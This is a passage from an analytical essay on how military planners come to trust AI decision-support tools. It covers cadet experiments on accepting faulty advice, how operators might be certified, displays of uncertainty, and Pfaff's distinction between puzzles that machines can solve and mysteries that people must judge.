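Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training, so they see the failures for themselves before using the software in operations. The cadets' results are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. However, a short course might move officers from caution to overconfidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it more than people who knew almost nothing.

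Training that shows only failures could also lead officers to reject good advice, the error that cadets made as often as the public did. Officers need to see cases where the program was right and they were wrong. An instructor could give them a mix of sound and faulty plans, have them accept or reject each one, and tell them afterwards how often they made each kind of mistake.

Armed forces could use such an exercise as a test for certifying operators, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has recommended for units. Under an international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, personnel should be trained to understand a system's limits. A certificate for attending a course would show little about how someone responds when the system recommends a bad plan.

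A realistic test would have to be long. Suppose examiners give each officer 20 faulty recommendations and pass anyone who accepts no more than two. An officer who accepts bad advice 18 per cent of the time, like the public in the aircraft study, would still have about a 27 per cent chance of passing. One who accepts it 8 per cent of the time, like the cadets, would have about a 21 per cent chance of failing. The test would also need sound recommendations, or an officer could pass by rejecting everything. Examiners would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model. And if only the operator is certified, a commander who sees the plan later can still trust it too much.

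Pfaff supports displaying uncertainty as a remedy. He sees uncertainty as a signal that the staff needs to adapt, rather than as a fault in the system. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when their advisor was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The matched public sample hardly responded to the difference.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random whatever its label, so the label did not indicate accuracy in this experiment. The cadets behaved sensibly given what they knew, but a false label would have misled them more than the public. Displayed confidence therefore helps only if testers have checked it under the conditions in which the staff works. A display should also identify the doubtful fact, such as the day-old radio intercept,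 so that someone can check it.

### Fitting the division of thinking to the problem

All these remedies depend on which parts of a problem people give to the machine. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI speeds up a headquarters and also moves some of the thinking from people to software, so that officers spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time working out what it means and how much risk to accept. He bases this partly on four years of watching the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI in targeting.

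Pfaff decides which work to move to machines by using the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data and computing power can often help to find. A mystery has no answer that anyone can confirm in time, however much data they collect. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, while an enemy's intention is usually a mystery. Machines can take on most of the puzzles, while people keep the judgement about mysteries and use machines to suggest possibilities.

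In the July game, the team asked a language model for a whole plan, which mixed a puzzle with a mystery. The puzzle was whether the plan exceeded the available resources, and a tool connected to the right figures could have solved it. The mystery was how the opponent would respond. The team then treated the result as if a machine had checked the plan against the available resources.

Pfaff gives an example of a better division of work, in which people supply the hypotheses and a model searches for evidence. Sensors pick up armoured vehicles too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack, and the model marks the pattern as unusual. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles could be a feint or could be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then set the model to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it updates its assessment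 as reports arrive.

Pfaff would judge such an arrangement by how well it suits its surroundings. He would ask, as he does of any headquarters and its software, whether together they notice what matters, explain it plausibly and revise the explanation in time. Because the surroundings change, the right division of work can change during an operation. For example, a program might plan routes in familiar country, and staff might resume the task when floods make its maps unreliable.

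Commanders and staffs have to judge how well a program suits the question at hand, but the program may already have anchored or weakened their judgement. A staff that has relied on a program for months may find the program's explanations plausible because its members have stopped producing any others. A written record would give the staff firmer evidence. Before opening the program, the intelligence section could write down what it expects the enemy to do in the next six hours, then later compare its forecast and the program's with what happened. After a few weeks, the section would have a rough idea of which questions the program answers better, and whether its own forecasts were getting worse.
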